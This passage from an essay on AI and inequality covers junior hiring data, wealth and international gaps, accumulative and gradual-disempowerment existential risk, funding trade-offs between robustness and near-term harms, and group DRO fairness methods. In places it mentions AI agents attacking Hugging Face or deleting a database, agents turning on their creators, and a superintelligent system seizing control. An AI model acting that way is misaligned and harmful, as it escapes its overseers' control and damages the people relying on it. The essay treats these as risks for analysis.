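Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler rely on online career profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also define juniors differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the gap among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk.

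Other evidence suggests that AI is not the cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University (2026), found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent penalty in occupations exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) considered the diagnosis in an earlier version of the payroll study flawed and helped raise the possibility that higher interest rates were responsible. However, accounting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates leaves the payroll result almost unchanged, which weakens that explanation.

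Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, their estimate falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt educated young people. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. Their sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but about 2 in a large government survey, and the survey figure could easily be zero.

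The best evidence that AI contributed to the gap in these payrolls is the difference between jobs where AI replaces work and jobs where it assists, because remote work would not obviously cause that difference. AI has probably contributed, but nobody has established how much, and the national effect may be considerably smaller. Studies of whole economies are consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and total employment, and others that found losses concentrated among junior workers and freelance writers.

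Missing out on a first job can have lasting effects, whatever the cause. Lambert and Schindler point out that people learn most of their job skills early in their careers, so a cohort that enters late may stay behind, and firms will later have fewer experienced people to hire. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler consider their finding grounds for optimism because managers can learn to train beginners remotely. If AI were mainly responsible, they write, the situation would call for more drastic policies.

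### When AI helps beginners most

Some research suggests that AI could reduce inequality at work. Lambert and Schindler cite studies, one of them co-written by Brynjolfsson, which emphasise that AI can support junior workers and make many jobs easier to enter. These studies and the payroll data could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the studies concern people who already have a job, while the payroll data concern who gets one.

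Suppose a help desk has to answer 1,000 queries a day. It employs 20 experienced workers, who answer 35 each, and 15 beginners, who answer 20 each. An AI assistant raises the experienced workers' output to 38 and the beginners' to 30. A researcher measuring productivity at this desk would conclude that AI had narrowed the gap between the two groups. But the experienced workers now answer 760 queries, so the desk needs only 8 beginners, instead of 15, to answer the other 240. It can make this reduction without firing anyone, by hiring fewer replacements as people leave.

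The result changes if cheaper service attracts more customers. At 1,210 queries a day, the desk would need all 15 beginners again. Whether AI narrows or widens the income gap therefore depends on demand as well as on whom it helps, so measuring productivity alone is not enough to tell.

### Wealth that grows by itself

Wages are only part of this kind of inequality. When a company replaces clerks with software, some of the money it saves goes to customers through lower prices and some to shareholders, who can reinvest it. If the shareholders' wealth grows by 6 percent a year and everyone else's by 2 percent, the ratio between the two doubles about every 18 years, even without any further unfair treatment.

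In the past, workers who lost their jobs to machines, or at least their children, could often find new work because growth raised demand and created tasks that machines could not do. Tokson and colleagues warn that AI might make this harder by leaving fewer tasks at which people have an advantage. If it did, most of the gains could go to a small group while workers bore much of the losses.

Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University and a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, raises the same concern in a column for Mint. He cites the *World Inequality Report 2026*, which reports that the richest 0.001 percent of people own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity, and that their wealth is growing faster than everyone else's. These figures cover wealth from every source, so they do not show how much AI has added. Basu worries mainly about the political influence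 that a few billionaires are gaining through news outlets and social media. They can use it to help defeat taxes that would reduce their fortunes, so their wealth could last through political influence as well as investment returns.

Payroll records are poor evidence of whether AI is widening the gap in wealth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured base salaries, which leave out bonuses and company shares, and they did not measure the profits of firms that use AI. The gap could therefore grow rapidly even while wages stay stable.

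### Countries without a share

The employment studies above come from rich countries and are weak evidence about poorer ones, where AI could do harm in a different way. For example, an American insurer might pay a firm in Manila $10 million a year to answer its customers' calls, then switch to an AI service from California for $3 million. Each year, the insurer would save $7 million, the AI company would earn $3 million and the Philippines would lose $10 million in export income. The American government could tax both companies and use some of the money to help Americans who lost similar jobs, but the Philippine government couldn't tax them because neither does business there.

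This makes unequal gains between countries harder to reverse than unequal incomes within one. People who lose from AI in the United States at least share a government with those who gain. The loss also leads to further losses, because the Californian company can spend its new revenue on chips and better models, while the Philippines has less money for the schools and power plants it would need to build its own AI industry.

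Basu's proposed remedy faces the same difficulty. He wants a "universal basic share", financed by wealth taxes, that would give ordinary people part of the world economy's profits. He acknowledges that if one country tried this alone, capital would leave, which could devastate its economy. The policy would need an international agreement, and he cites the World Trade Organization and international labour conventions as arrangements that once would have seemed impossible. Those precedents show that countries can agree on common rules, but governments that sign trade agreements gain access to each other's markets. A country that hosts the richest AI companies would gain much less from sharing their profits.

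AI might also help poorer countries catch up. A good diagnostic assistant could help a nurse in a village without a doctor more than a specialist in Boston, much as the help desk's assistant helps beginners more. But the clinic would need electricity and an internet connection, and the benefit would also depend on what the foreign supplier charges once the clinic relies on the assistant.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

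The loops described so far could make inequality last for generations. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that harms of this kind could also contribute to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk, in her terms, is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

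She illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and corporate resistance to taxation has kept a basic income from working properly. Surveillance is everywhere, and AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, people don't believe officials, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

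In this story, inequality makes recovery from the blackout harder, though it does not cause the blackout. People who already distrust each other and their institutions are less likely to cooperate in an emergency. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. The story is a thought experiment, and she attaches no probability to it. She also acknowledges that researchers do not yet have good methods for estimating how such harms combine or for telling when they approach a dangerous level.

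Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government until they can no longer recover it, through "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". A government that depends on income tax has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed, and workers can strike. If AI does nearly all the work, governments and companies lose that reason, and strikes no longer give people leverage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also traces a path from the widespread use of capable AI to the loss of paid work, and finally to people who cannot afford to survive.

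Like the targeting tool Lavender, every AI system in this argument could work exactly as its owner intends, so better testing would not remove the danger. But the process has hardly begun, if at all. Employment in the ADP sample was still growing in June 2026, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they are writing about much more capable systems, but then the data give their argument little support for now.

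In another 2026 Mint column, Basu responds to warnings that AI could kill everyone. He writes that AI agents might turn on their creators, but he finds it more realistic that a handful of extremely rich people will use powerful AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship modeled on North Korea. Owners of large numbers of AI agents could become more powerful than most governments.

Basu gives no estimate to support this ranking, but the scenario is worth taking seriously because every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who might refuse orders. Obedient AI agents could do much of that work. Such a regime would depend on reliable AI, however, and an oligarch whose agents behaved like the ones that attacked Hugging Face might soon lose power.

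### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these slow scenarios leave out resistance. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but none that slows it down. He argues that society in their accounts slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies or changed how they used them. He borrows a metaphor from the history of warfare, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

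Resistance would bring in a correction from outside the loop, as the residents' reports did in the two districts. Leaving it out is a serious omission, because resistance makes a smooth decline into powerlessness less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues also argue that resistance might stop working, since strikes and elections restrain the powerful only as long as they need workers or voters. So a great deal depends on whether people object strongly enough while their labour and votes are still needed. The evidence on young workers is a little discouraging, because people who never get hired are harder to organise than people who lose their jobs together.

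Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke severe social conflict before the technology arrives, a rupture he calls a "social singularity". Opposition might stop a slow decline but cause a crisis of its own.

### Does the word "existential" fit?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that, even if all of this is true, inequality is not an existential risk because humanity has survived and rebuilt after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did.

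Kasirzadeh's reply shows that a collapse could be global, but an existential catastrophe must also be permanent. The pandemic spread to every continent, yet economies recovered. Interconnection can also help recovery, since an undamaged region can send food, fuel and engineers to a damaged one. To complete the argument, she would need to explain why survivors could never rebuild. The story of 2040 includes this possibility without explaining it.

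A lasting dictatorship comes closer to meeting the definition, but it could still be far from permanent. To use invented numbers, a regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has about a 13 percent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.1 percent, the regime would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Someone who calls concentrated power an existential risk therefore has to argue that AI would make revolt, reform, foreign rivals and quarrels among the rulers all extremely unlikely to bring the regime down, and would keep them so.

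By this standard, the three kinds of inequality differ greatly. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did serious harm, but the researchers could design a remedy for its faults. A large wealth gap is reversible while poorer people still have votes or labour to bargain with. A gap between countries may be harder to close, but poor countries have become rich before. Inequality becomes a plausible existential risk only when it gives a small group control that nobody can take back, or when it leaves people in general with no influence over the systems they depend on.

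The other cases are still important. A society could deny a group jobs and medical care for two hundred years without threatening humanity's survival, and the people denied them would have good reason to demand that this be fixed first. Advocates who call such a harm existential may draw attention to it, but they also have to defend the claim that it is permanent, which they usually don't need and often can't support.

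### One endpoint, different remedies

If entrenched inequality and unreliable AI could both end in catastrophe, it is tempting to conclude that work on one is also work on the other. That does not follow. Smoking and asbestos can both cause lung cancer, but removing the asbestos from a building doesn't help anyone there to stop smoking. Even the three arguments that connect inequality with catastrophe recommend different things:

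| Argument | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms leave society too weak to survive a shock | Bodies that watch particular sectors and share data on how harms combine, along with central oversight of advanced AI |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence because institutions stop needing them | Limits on the growth of AI's influence, ways to strengthen people's influence, international coordination |
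| Basu | A few owners of AI seize power | Taxes on extreme wealth, with the money going to people on low incomes |

A wealth tax would not make an AI agent less likely to delete a database, and a reliable agent could still work for a dictator. Some remedies could even conflict. Kasirzadeh suggests that decisive risks call for centralised control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Basu draws nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and in his view restraint came after others acquired the bomb. Allowing very few organisations to build advanced AI may appeal to someone who fears runaway AI, but someone who fears oligarchs will ask who controls those organisations.

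Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two kinds of oversight, and wants researchers to give as much attention to how social harms build up as to how a superintelligent system might fail. Her argument therefore supports research on how harms combine more directly than it supports work on present harms in general, and she says that not all social risks have existential implications.

To count its hiring audit as protection against catastrophe, the foundation from the beginning would have to believe that biased hiring software is widespread, that it lowers trust or deepens poverty enough to weaken society, that the weakness would turn a survivable shock into a permanent collapse, and that the audit would change this. Each claim is uncertain, and all four are less likely to be true together than any one is alone, as with the five steps from unreliable AI to extinction. A much simpler reason for the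 audit is that it could get qualified people hired this year.

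## When does a limited budget force an all-or-nothing choice?

The foundation with a single grant had to choose because it couldn't split the grant. Most funders can divide their money. Suppose the foundation now has $100 million for two programmes, robustness (R) and near-term harms (N), and wants to do as much good as it can. It gives $*x* million to R and $(100 − *x*) million to N.

If returns are constant, each extra million does as much good as the last. When a million does *a* units of good in R and *b* units in N, giving *x* million to R and the rest of the 100 million to N does *ax* + *b*(100 − *x*) units of good in total. Moving a million from N to R always changes that total by *a* − *b*, so even a small difference between the causes makes the best choice all-or-nothing. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2.9, for example, the foundation should give all 100 million to R.

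Usually, though, returns diminish. The first million spent on hiring audits might pay for checking the software that most large employers use, and the fiftieth for checking products that hardly anyone uses. As the foundation moves money from N to R, each additional million does less good in R and would have done more in N. The foundation should stop when the next million would do equal good in either.

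To find that point, we need to know how fast returns diminish. For convenience, we can assume that the good done in a cause equals a weight, *w*, times the natural logarithm of all the money anyone has spent on it, *s*. Every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, and the marginal return is *w*/*s*. Marginal returns on robustness (R) and near-term harms (N) are equal when *w*_R/*s*_R = *w*_N/*s*_N, so total spending on the two causes should be in proportion to their weights.

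| Weights of R and N | Others have already spent (R and N) | Best split of the foundation's 100 | Marginal return in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | Nothing | 75 and 25 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 and 1 | Nothing | 99.9 and 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 and 1 | 300 and 20 | 15 and 85 | 0.0095 |

With a weight of 1,000 on robustness and 1 on near-term harms, near-term harms get about $100,000 of the $100 million. So even with diminishing returns, the lower-weighted cause can get very little. Even that $100,000 depends on the logarithm, which makes the first dollar in any cause infinitely valuable. If others had already spent $300 million on robustness and $20 million on near-term harms, near-term harms would get nothing, because another million would do 0.05 units of good there and at least 2.5 in robustness.

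In the last row, the foundation gives R three times the weight of N and still puts most of its money into N. Total spending will be 420, and R's three-quarter share is 315. Other funders have already supplied 300 of that, so the foundation adds only 15. What others have spent can therefore matter as much as the weights. It also affects how much good a mistake would lose. Giving all 100 to N would achieve 99 percent of the good of the best split, while giving all 100 to R would achieve only 48 percent.

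### Thresholds, shared projects and careers

Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size, so these calculations, which assume that a little money does a little good, don't apply to them. Suppose a testing laboratory and an audit team each need $60 million to function. A foundation with $100 million can fund only one of them, unless another funder contributes the missing $20 million. If it gave each $50 million, neither could function.

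A project that serves both causes can also remove the need to choose, but this is less likely when one cause is weighted far more heavily than the other. Suppose a specialised project does one unit of work on its own cause per million spent, a shared project does 0.8 units on each, and returns are constant, for simplicity. If robustness has a weight of 3 and fairness a weight of 1, the shared project is worth 3.2 per million and a specialised robustness project is worth 3, so the shared project is better. If the weights are 1,000 and 1, the shared project is worth 800.8 and the specialised one 1,000. At those weights, a shared project that did equally well on both causes would be better only if it were more than 99.9 percent as good for robustness as the specialised one, so someone who holds them will give up almost no robustness to gain some fairness.

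The total budget may also grow. If a scandal over hiring software persuades a legislature to spend 40 on near-term harms, R loses nothing as long as the legislature doesn't take that money from R. In the first row of the table, R would even gain if the foundation noticed and adjusted. N would already have more than its quarter of the total, so the foundation would give R all 100 instead of 75.

Careers are harder to divide than budgets. A researcher who spends half her week on agent testing and half on discrimination law may never get good at either. Her work is also too small a share of the total to change the marginal returns, so it makes sense for her to work entirely where they are higher. The same applies to small donors. With 300 million already spent on R and 20 million on N, the first donor to give a million should choose N, and so should the next. The marginal returns become equal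 only after N has received another 80 million, and the remaining 20 million then divides into 15 million for R and 5 million for N. Society can therefore fund both even if hardly anyone splits their own money or time.

### When the stakes are enormous

A well-known argument produces weights far more lopsided than 1,000 to 1. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He imagines a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^−8, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

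*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, Bostrom's minute reduction in existential risk would do as much good as $500 billion spent on bed nets, which is more than any hiring audit could do.

The argument needs ethical premises as well as large numbers. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, names four questions on which the answer turns:

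1. Is it important that people exist in the future?
2. If so, does each further period of flourishing add less value than the one before?
3. Should we discount future benefits?
4. Should we maximise expected value in a one-off gamble with a low probability and high stakes?

He answers yes, no, no and yes, and concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority.

Someone who counts only people now alive can still care about extinction, because it would kill all of them. A 1 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and at $5,000 a life, removing that risk would be worth $400 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance is 8 expected deaths, so removing it would be worth $40,000. On this view, the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on how likely it is. Bostrom also counts future people, and he thinks the future is so large that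 even a tiny probability of extinction is enough to justify working to prevent it.

### How much future is there to save?

Thorstad accepts the ethics of Bostrom's side for the sake of argument but disputes its arithmetic. He argues that Bostrom's reduction in risk is larger than it looks. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Some prominent estimates for this century are 15 to 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times higher. People today may be able to lower the risk in their own century or the next few, but they can do little about the risk a million centuries from now.

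His companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, calculates the value of lowering only this century's risk. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the constant risk of extinction per century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5 centuries, a gain of 0.1 centuries. Cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 percentage points, but to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same.

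On these assumptions, a higher risk gives no extra reason to act, and eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth exactly one more century of human life. That is still worth a lot, but it's nowhere near 10^16 lives. The result changes when the assumptions do:

| Assumption about the future | Value of cutting a 20 percent risk this century by a tenth |
|---|---|
| Every century has equal value, and the risk stays at 20 percent | 0.1 centuries |
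| Value grows steadily (the tenth century is worth 10 times this one) | 0.5 centuries |
| Value grows with the square of time (the tenth is worth 100 times this one) | 4.5 centuries |
| Equal value, but the risk falls to 0.1 percent after this century | 20 centuries |
| Equal value, but the risk falls to one in a million after this century | 20,000 centuries |

The last two rows apply Thorstad's formula to what he calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. He considers the hypothesis the best way to rescue Bostrom's conclusion, but not well supported.

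A defender doesn't have to show that the hypothesis is likely, because even a 1 percent chance that the last row is correct adds 200 centuries to the expected value, far more than the first three rows. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point by quoting Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. This is a good reply, since nobody has strong evidence that the risk will stay high forever. But it makes the weights depend on a guess about distant centuries, and a different guess can change them a thousandfold.

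Thorstad also thinks Bostrom's side overlooks how different dangers interact. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. On one of their three estimates of that risk, the cost was $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates it on the assumption that humanity faces a 20 percent risk per century from all sources. Many of the people saved from a plague would then later lose their future to something else, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

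Spending on AI risk might do better in the same calculation, because the result depends on how much of the total risk a programme addresses. Ten billion people live 10^12 years in a century. By Thorstad's formula, cutting one danger by 1 percent this century adds 1 percent of those years, multiplied by that danger's share of all existential risk. If AI accounted for half of all existential risk, spending $250 billion to cut the danger from AI by 1 percent would add 5 billion years of life at $50 each, which is less than the charities need. AI risk can therefore remain a high priority even after Thorstad's corrections remove the astronomical weights, provided that AI is a large part of the danger and that money can reduce it.

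Thorstad's remaining objection concerns the number of future people. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline, perhaps permanently. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. Bostrom's reduction of 10^−8 would then save about 300 future lives instead of 100 million. Thorstad acknowledges that projections this far ahead could be wrong.

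Settling other planets could make the future population far larger, but how much larger depends on how fast people spread. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared two ways to spend a million dollars. One was certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other made extinction in the next thousand years slightly less likely. If humanity later spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing the risk of extinction is the better choice as long as the later risk stays below 0.0135 percent a year. Thorstad assumed that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before its people move on. The later risk then has to be about ten times lower for the work on extinction to be the better choice, and at Tarsney's threshold the 10,000 years of healthy life do 500 times as much good.

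None of this shows that the money should go to hiring audits. Thorstad compares existential risk with global health, and he points out in his 2026 paper that doubts about AI catastrophe also make work on poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive. If the foundation is free to fund anything, money spent on a hiring audit could have bought bed nets instead. The audit's defenders would have to show that it does comparable good, or argue that fairness matters in a way that years of life do not capture.

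### Guesses and rights

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take the second route. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, they say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that calculations like Bostrom's are falsely precise. Probabilities of AI catastrophe come from asking experts about something that has never happened, rather than from observed frequencies, as with coin tosses. Anyone who multiplies even a 1 percent guess by nearly endless future generations can dismiss every present harm as trivial.

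They also suspect a bias towards dangers that are easy to model. They consider a slow collapse like the one Kasirzadeh describes, starting with violations of human rights and the loss of democracy, about as plausible as one caused by AI with the wrong goals. They concede that establishing how common the bias is would require empirical research. Their deeper objection is that counting lives seems neutral but leaves no room for dignity, or for rights that nobody may trade away for benefits elsewhere.

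Loi and colleagues conclude that *longtermists*, who let effects on the far future dominate their decisions, cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. This conclusion is too strong, because Thorstad uses the same method with different inputs and often finds in favor of global health. The objection about rights is harder to answer, because better calculations would not resolve it.

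In response to the complaint about guesswork, Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that people who manage risks nearly always work with rough and contested probabilities, and have no alternative when they cannot avoid choosing. The foundation also doesn't know how often a hiring audit leads employers to change their software.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to cite, and the company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. A rough estimate from the right engineers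 would have been enough to delay the launch.

Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Courts make it hard to convict because punishing an innocent person is so bad, and Price similarly puts the burden of proof on those who would set aside warnings about extinction. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights.

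One objection is that someone could then hold the world to ransom by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. Price accepts that this is reasonable in general, but says it doesn't apply here because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

A danger can be worth studying even if it doesn't justify a large share of the budget. A one in 10 million chance of losing 8 billion people is 800 expected deaths. At $5,000 a life, removing that chance would be worth $4 million, counting only people now alive. That could pay for a serious study but hardly for a global programme. Justifying more would require a much higher probability or counting the value of future generations. Loi and colleagues could also apply Price's principle to their own example, since a collapse that began with the loss of democracy would be just as disastrous.

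Price thinks limited money favours an integrated approach, because researchers who specialise too narrowly waste effort. That may be true for a research institute, but it is less clear for someone deciding between agent testing and discrimination law.

### Giving each moral outlook a share

The foundation's board might still be unsure which moral outlook is right. Suppose it is 60 percent confident in a future-focused outlook that gives R and N weights of 1,000 and 1, and 40 percent confident in a present-focused outlook that gives them weights of 1 and 3. Averaging the weights by confidence gives 600.4 for R and 1.8 for N, so R gets 99.7 of the 100. Even if the board were only 1 percent confident in the future-focused outlook, R would get 79, because that outlook's weight for R is so much larger than the other weights.

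Averaging also needs a common unit. If followers of one outlook count lives and followers of the other count rights, nobody knows how many lives equal one right. The board could change the average by multiplying all of one outlook's weights by ten, without changing anything its followers believe.

*Worldview diversification* avoids this by dividing the money instead of averaging the weights. The board could appoint one manager for each outlook and give the future-focused manager 60 and the present-focused manager 40. The future-focused manager would put nearly all of the 60 into R. The present-focused manager wants a quarter of all spending to go to R, but R already has far more than that, so all 40 go to N. In total, about 60 goes to R and 40 to N, and this split stays the same even if the future-focused weights rise from 1,000 to a million.

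This method has its own problems. Someone has to decide what counts as one outlook, and a faction that split into two might claim two shares. By the future-focused manager's standards, the 40 that goes to N is almost entirely wasted. A manager with a very small share may also have no influence at all. If the future-focused manager had only 1 to spend and put it into R, the other manager would add 24 instead of 25, and R would still get 25 in total.

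A fixed share is also a poor way to represent a right. If a city's hiring software discriminates, the city has to repair it or stop using it, whatever else the money could do. In the model, a duty like this is a minimum. If the repair costs 10, the city sets aside 10 and then divides the other 90. Loi and colleagues want to put rights first, which is closer to setting a minimum. They do not call for dividing funds among outlooks.

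### Is it like researching several diseases?

People who want to pursue both causes often compare them with medical research. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write that society can address catastrophic and present risks at the same time, just as it researches different diseases at once. Like Kasirzadeh, they think the two kinds of risk are connected.

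The comparison with medical research refutes the all-or-nothing framing, but causes can compete for money. If a medical agency with $100 million gives cancer another million, it has a million less for malaria. It can still have good reasons to fund both, because returns on cancer research diminish, cancer specialists can't easily switch to malaria, and a discovery about the immune system might help with both diseases. The comparison applies to AI to the extent that work on robustness and near-term harms has the same features.

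But doctors who disagree about priorities can at least compare diseases by deaths or years of healthy life, whereas Bostrom and AlgorithmWatch disagree about what to count. An agency that gave one disease a thousand times the weight of another would spend very little on the second, even if reminded that it could research both.

Cancer research does not make malaria worse, but some critics, including Lazar and his co-authors, think that warnings about extinction strengthen the companies whose products do harm now. If they are right, some efforts to prevent catastrophe worsen present harms, and a larger budget would not end that conflict.

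## Does making AI more robust also make it fairer?

If one project could make AI both more robust and fairer, the foundation could fund it and avoid the choice. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, AI safety researcher Krakovna (2018) suggested two problems for such projects to tackle. One is interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. The other is adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Both problems matter for current systems and for much more advanced ones, so she wanted more people to work on them now with later systems in mind.

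A solution to a problem that both sides care about may not serve both. For example, making face recognition harder to fool could also make it less accurate for some of the people it has to recognise. Much depends on which kind of failure developers train a model to avoid.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible. When most users belong to one group, the average mostly reflects how well the model serves them, and it can look good even if the model often fails everyone else. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the error of the worst-served group instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, express this goal in a formula:

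min_θ max_g E_(x,y)∼P_g [ℓ(θ; (x, y))]

- θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, which training sets.
- g is a group, such as speakers with a particular accent, and P_g is the data from that group.
- (x, y) is one example, where x is the input, such as a recording, and y is the correct answer.
- ℓ is the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's answer is.
- E is the average over all of the group's examples.

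"Max" picks out the group with the highest average loss, and "min" chooses the settings that make this loss as low as possible.

Suppose 90 percent of a service's users belong to a majority and 10 percent to a minority. Model A is right 95 percent of the time for the majority and 60 percent for the minority, so its average is 91.5 percent. Model B scores 90 and 80 percent, for an average of 89. Ordinary training would favour A, and group DRO would favour B. But the mix of users can change, perhaps because the service expands into another region:

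| Minority's share of users | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.25% | 89.5% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 89% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 85% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% |

Once the minority makes up more than a fifth of users, B is more accurate overall. If the minority shrinks, A's lead grows. But the worst possible mix for either model consists entirely of the group it serves worst, so its accuracy for that group is also its worst-case accuracy. Fairness and robustness are therefore the same goal here. This worst case only covers changes in the mix of groups that the developer listed, not attacks or new groups of users.

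Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO by training a model on 162,770 photographs of celebrities to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well by associating blond hair with women. Ordinary training produced an average accuracy of 94.8 percent, but only 41.1 percent for the worst-served combination of sex and hair colour. At first, group DRO did no better, because the network was large enough to fit the training photographs almost perfectly in every group. That left almost no training error to reduce, and the network's mistakes appeared only on new photographs. When the researchers also restricted how closely the network could fit the training data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 86.7 percent, while the average fell only to 93.5 percent.

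The method has spread from hair colour to more serious uses. *FAST-CAD* (2025) applies it to stroke diagnosis, with 12 demographic groups. Each group has a weight that determines how much its errors count. At each update, the program multiplies each weight by e^(ηR), where R is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. With η at 1 and two equally weighted groups whose losses are 0.4 and 0.1, the weights become about 57 and 43 percent. Errors in the group with the higher loss then count more in the next update.

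### When badly served users leave

This form of group DRO requires developers to know which group each training example comes from, but online services often lack this information. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents a version that works without it and examines what happens when users can leave.

In one of their simulations, two groups of 1,000 people start with similar accuracy. The more errors a group experiences, the more of its members leave, and the company retrains its model on data from those who remain. By chance, one group ends up slightly smaller. Ordinary training then makes the model slightly more accurate for the larger group, so more of the smaller group leave, and after 500 rounds almost none are left. The company's average accuracy could hide this, because the people who left are no longer in the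 data.

To remedy this, the researchers ignored examples whose loss was below a threshold and gave extra weight to those far above it. A badly served group has many high losses, so it gets more weight without anyone having to identify its members. In the simulation, this kept the minority's accuracy at about 80 percent.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and standard American English, then asked 1,000 online workers to reproduce tweets with them. Among workers given tweets in African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70 to 85 percent. Satisfaction among workers given standard English tweets fell slightly. Over time, such differences in retention can greatly change a group's size. If 100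 new users join every month, a group settles at about 333 members when 70 percent of existing users stay each month, and at about 667 when 85 percent stay.

However, the researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect. The researchers also only simulated what would happen over time, and a survey answer is weaker evidence than a user actually leaving.

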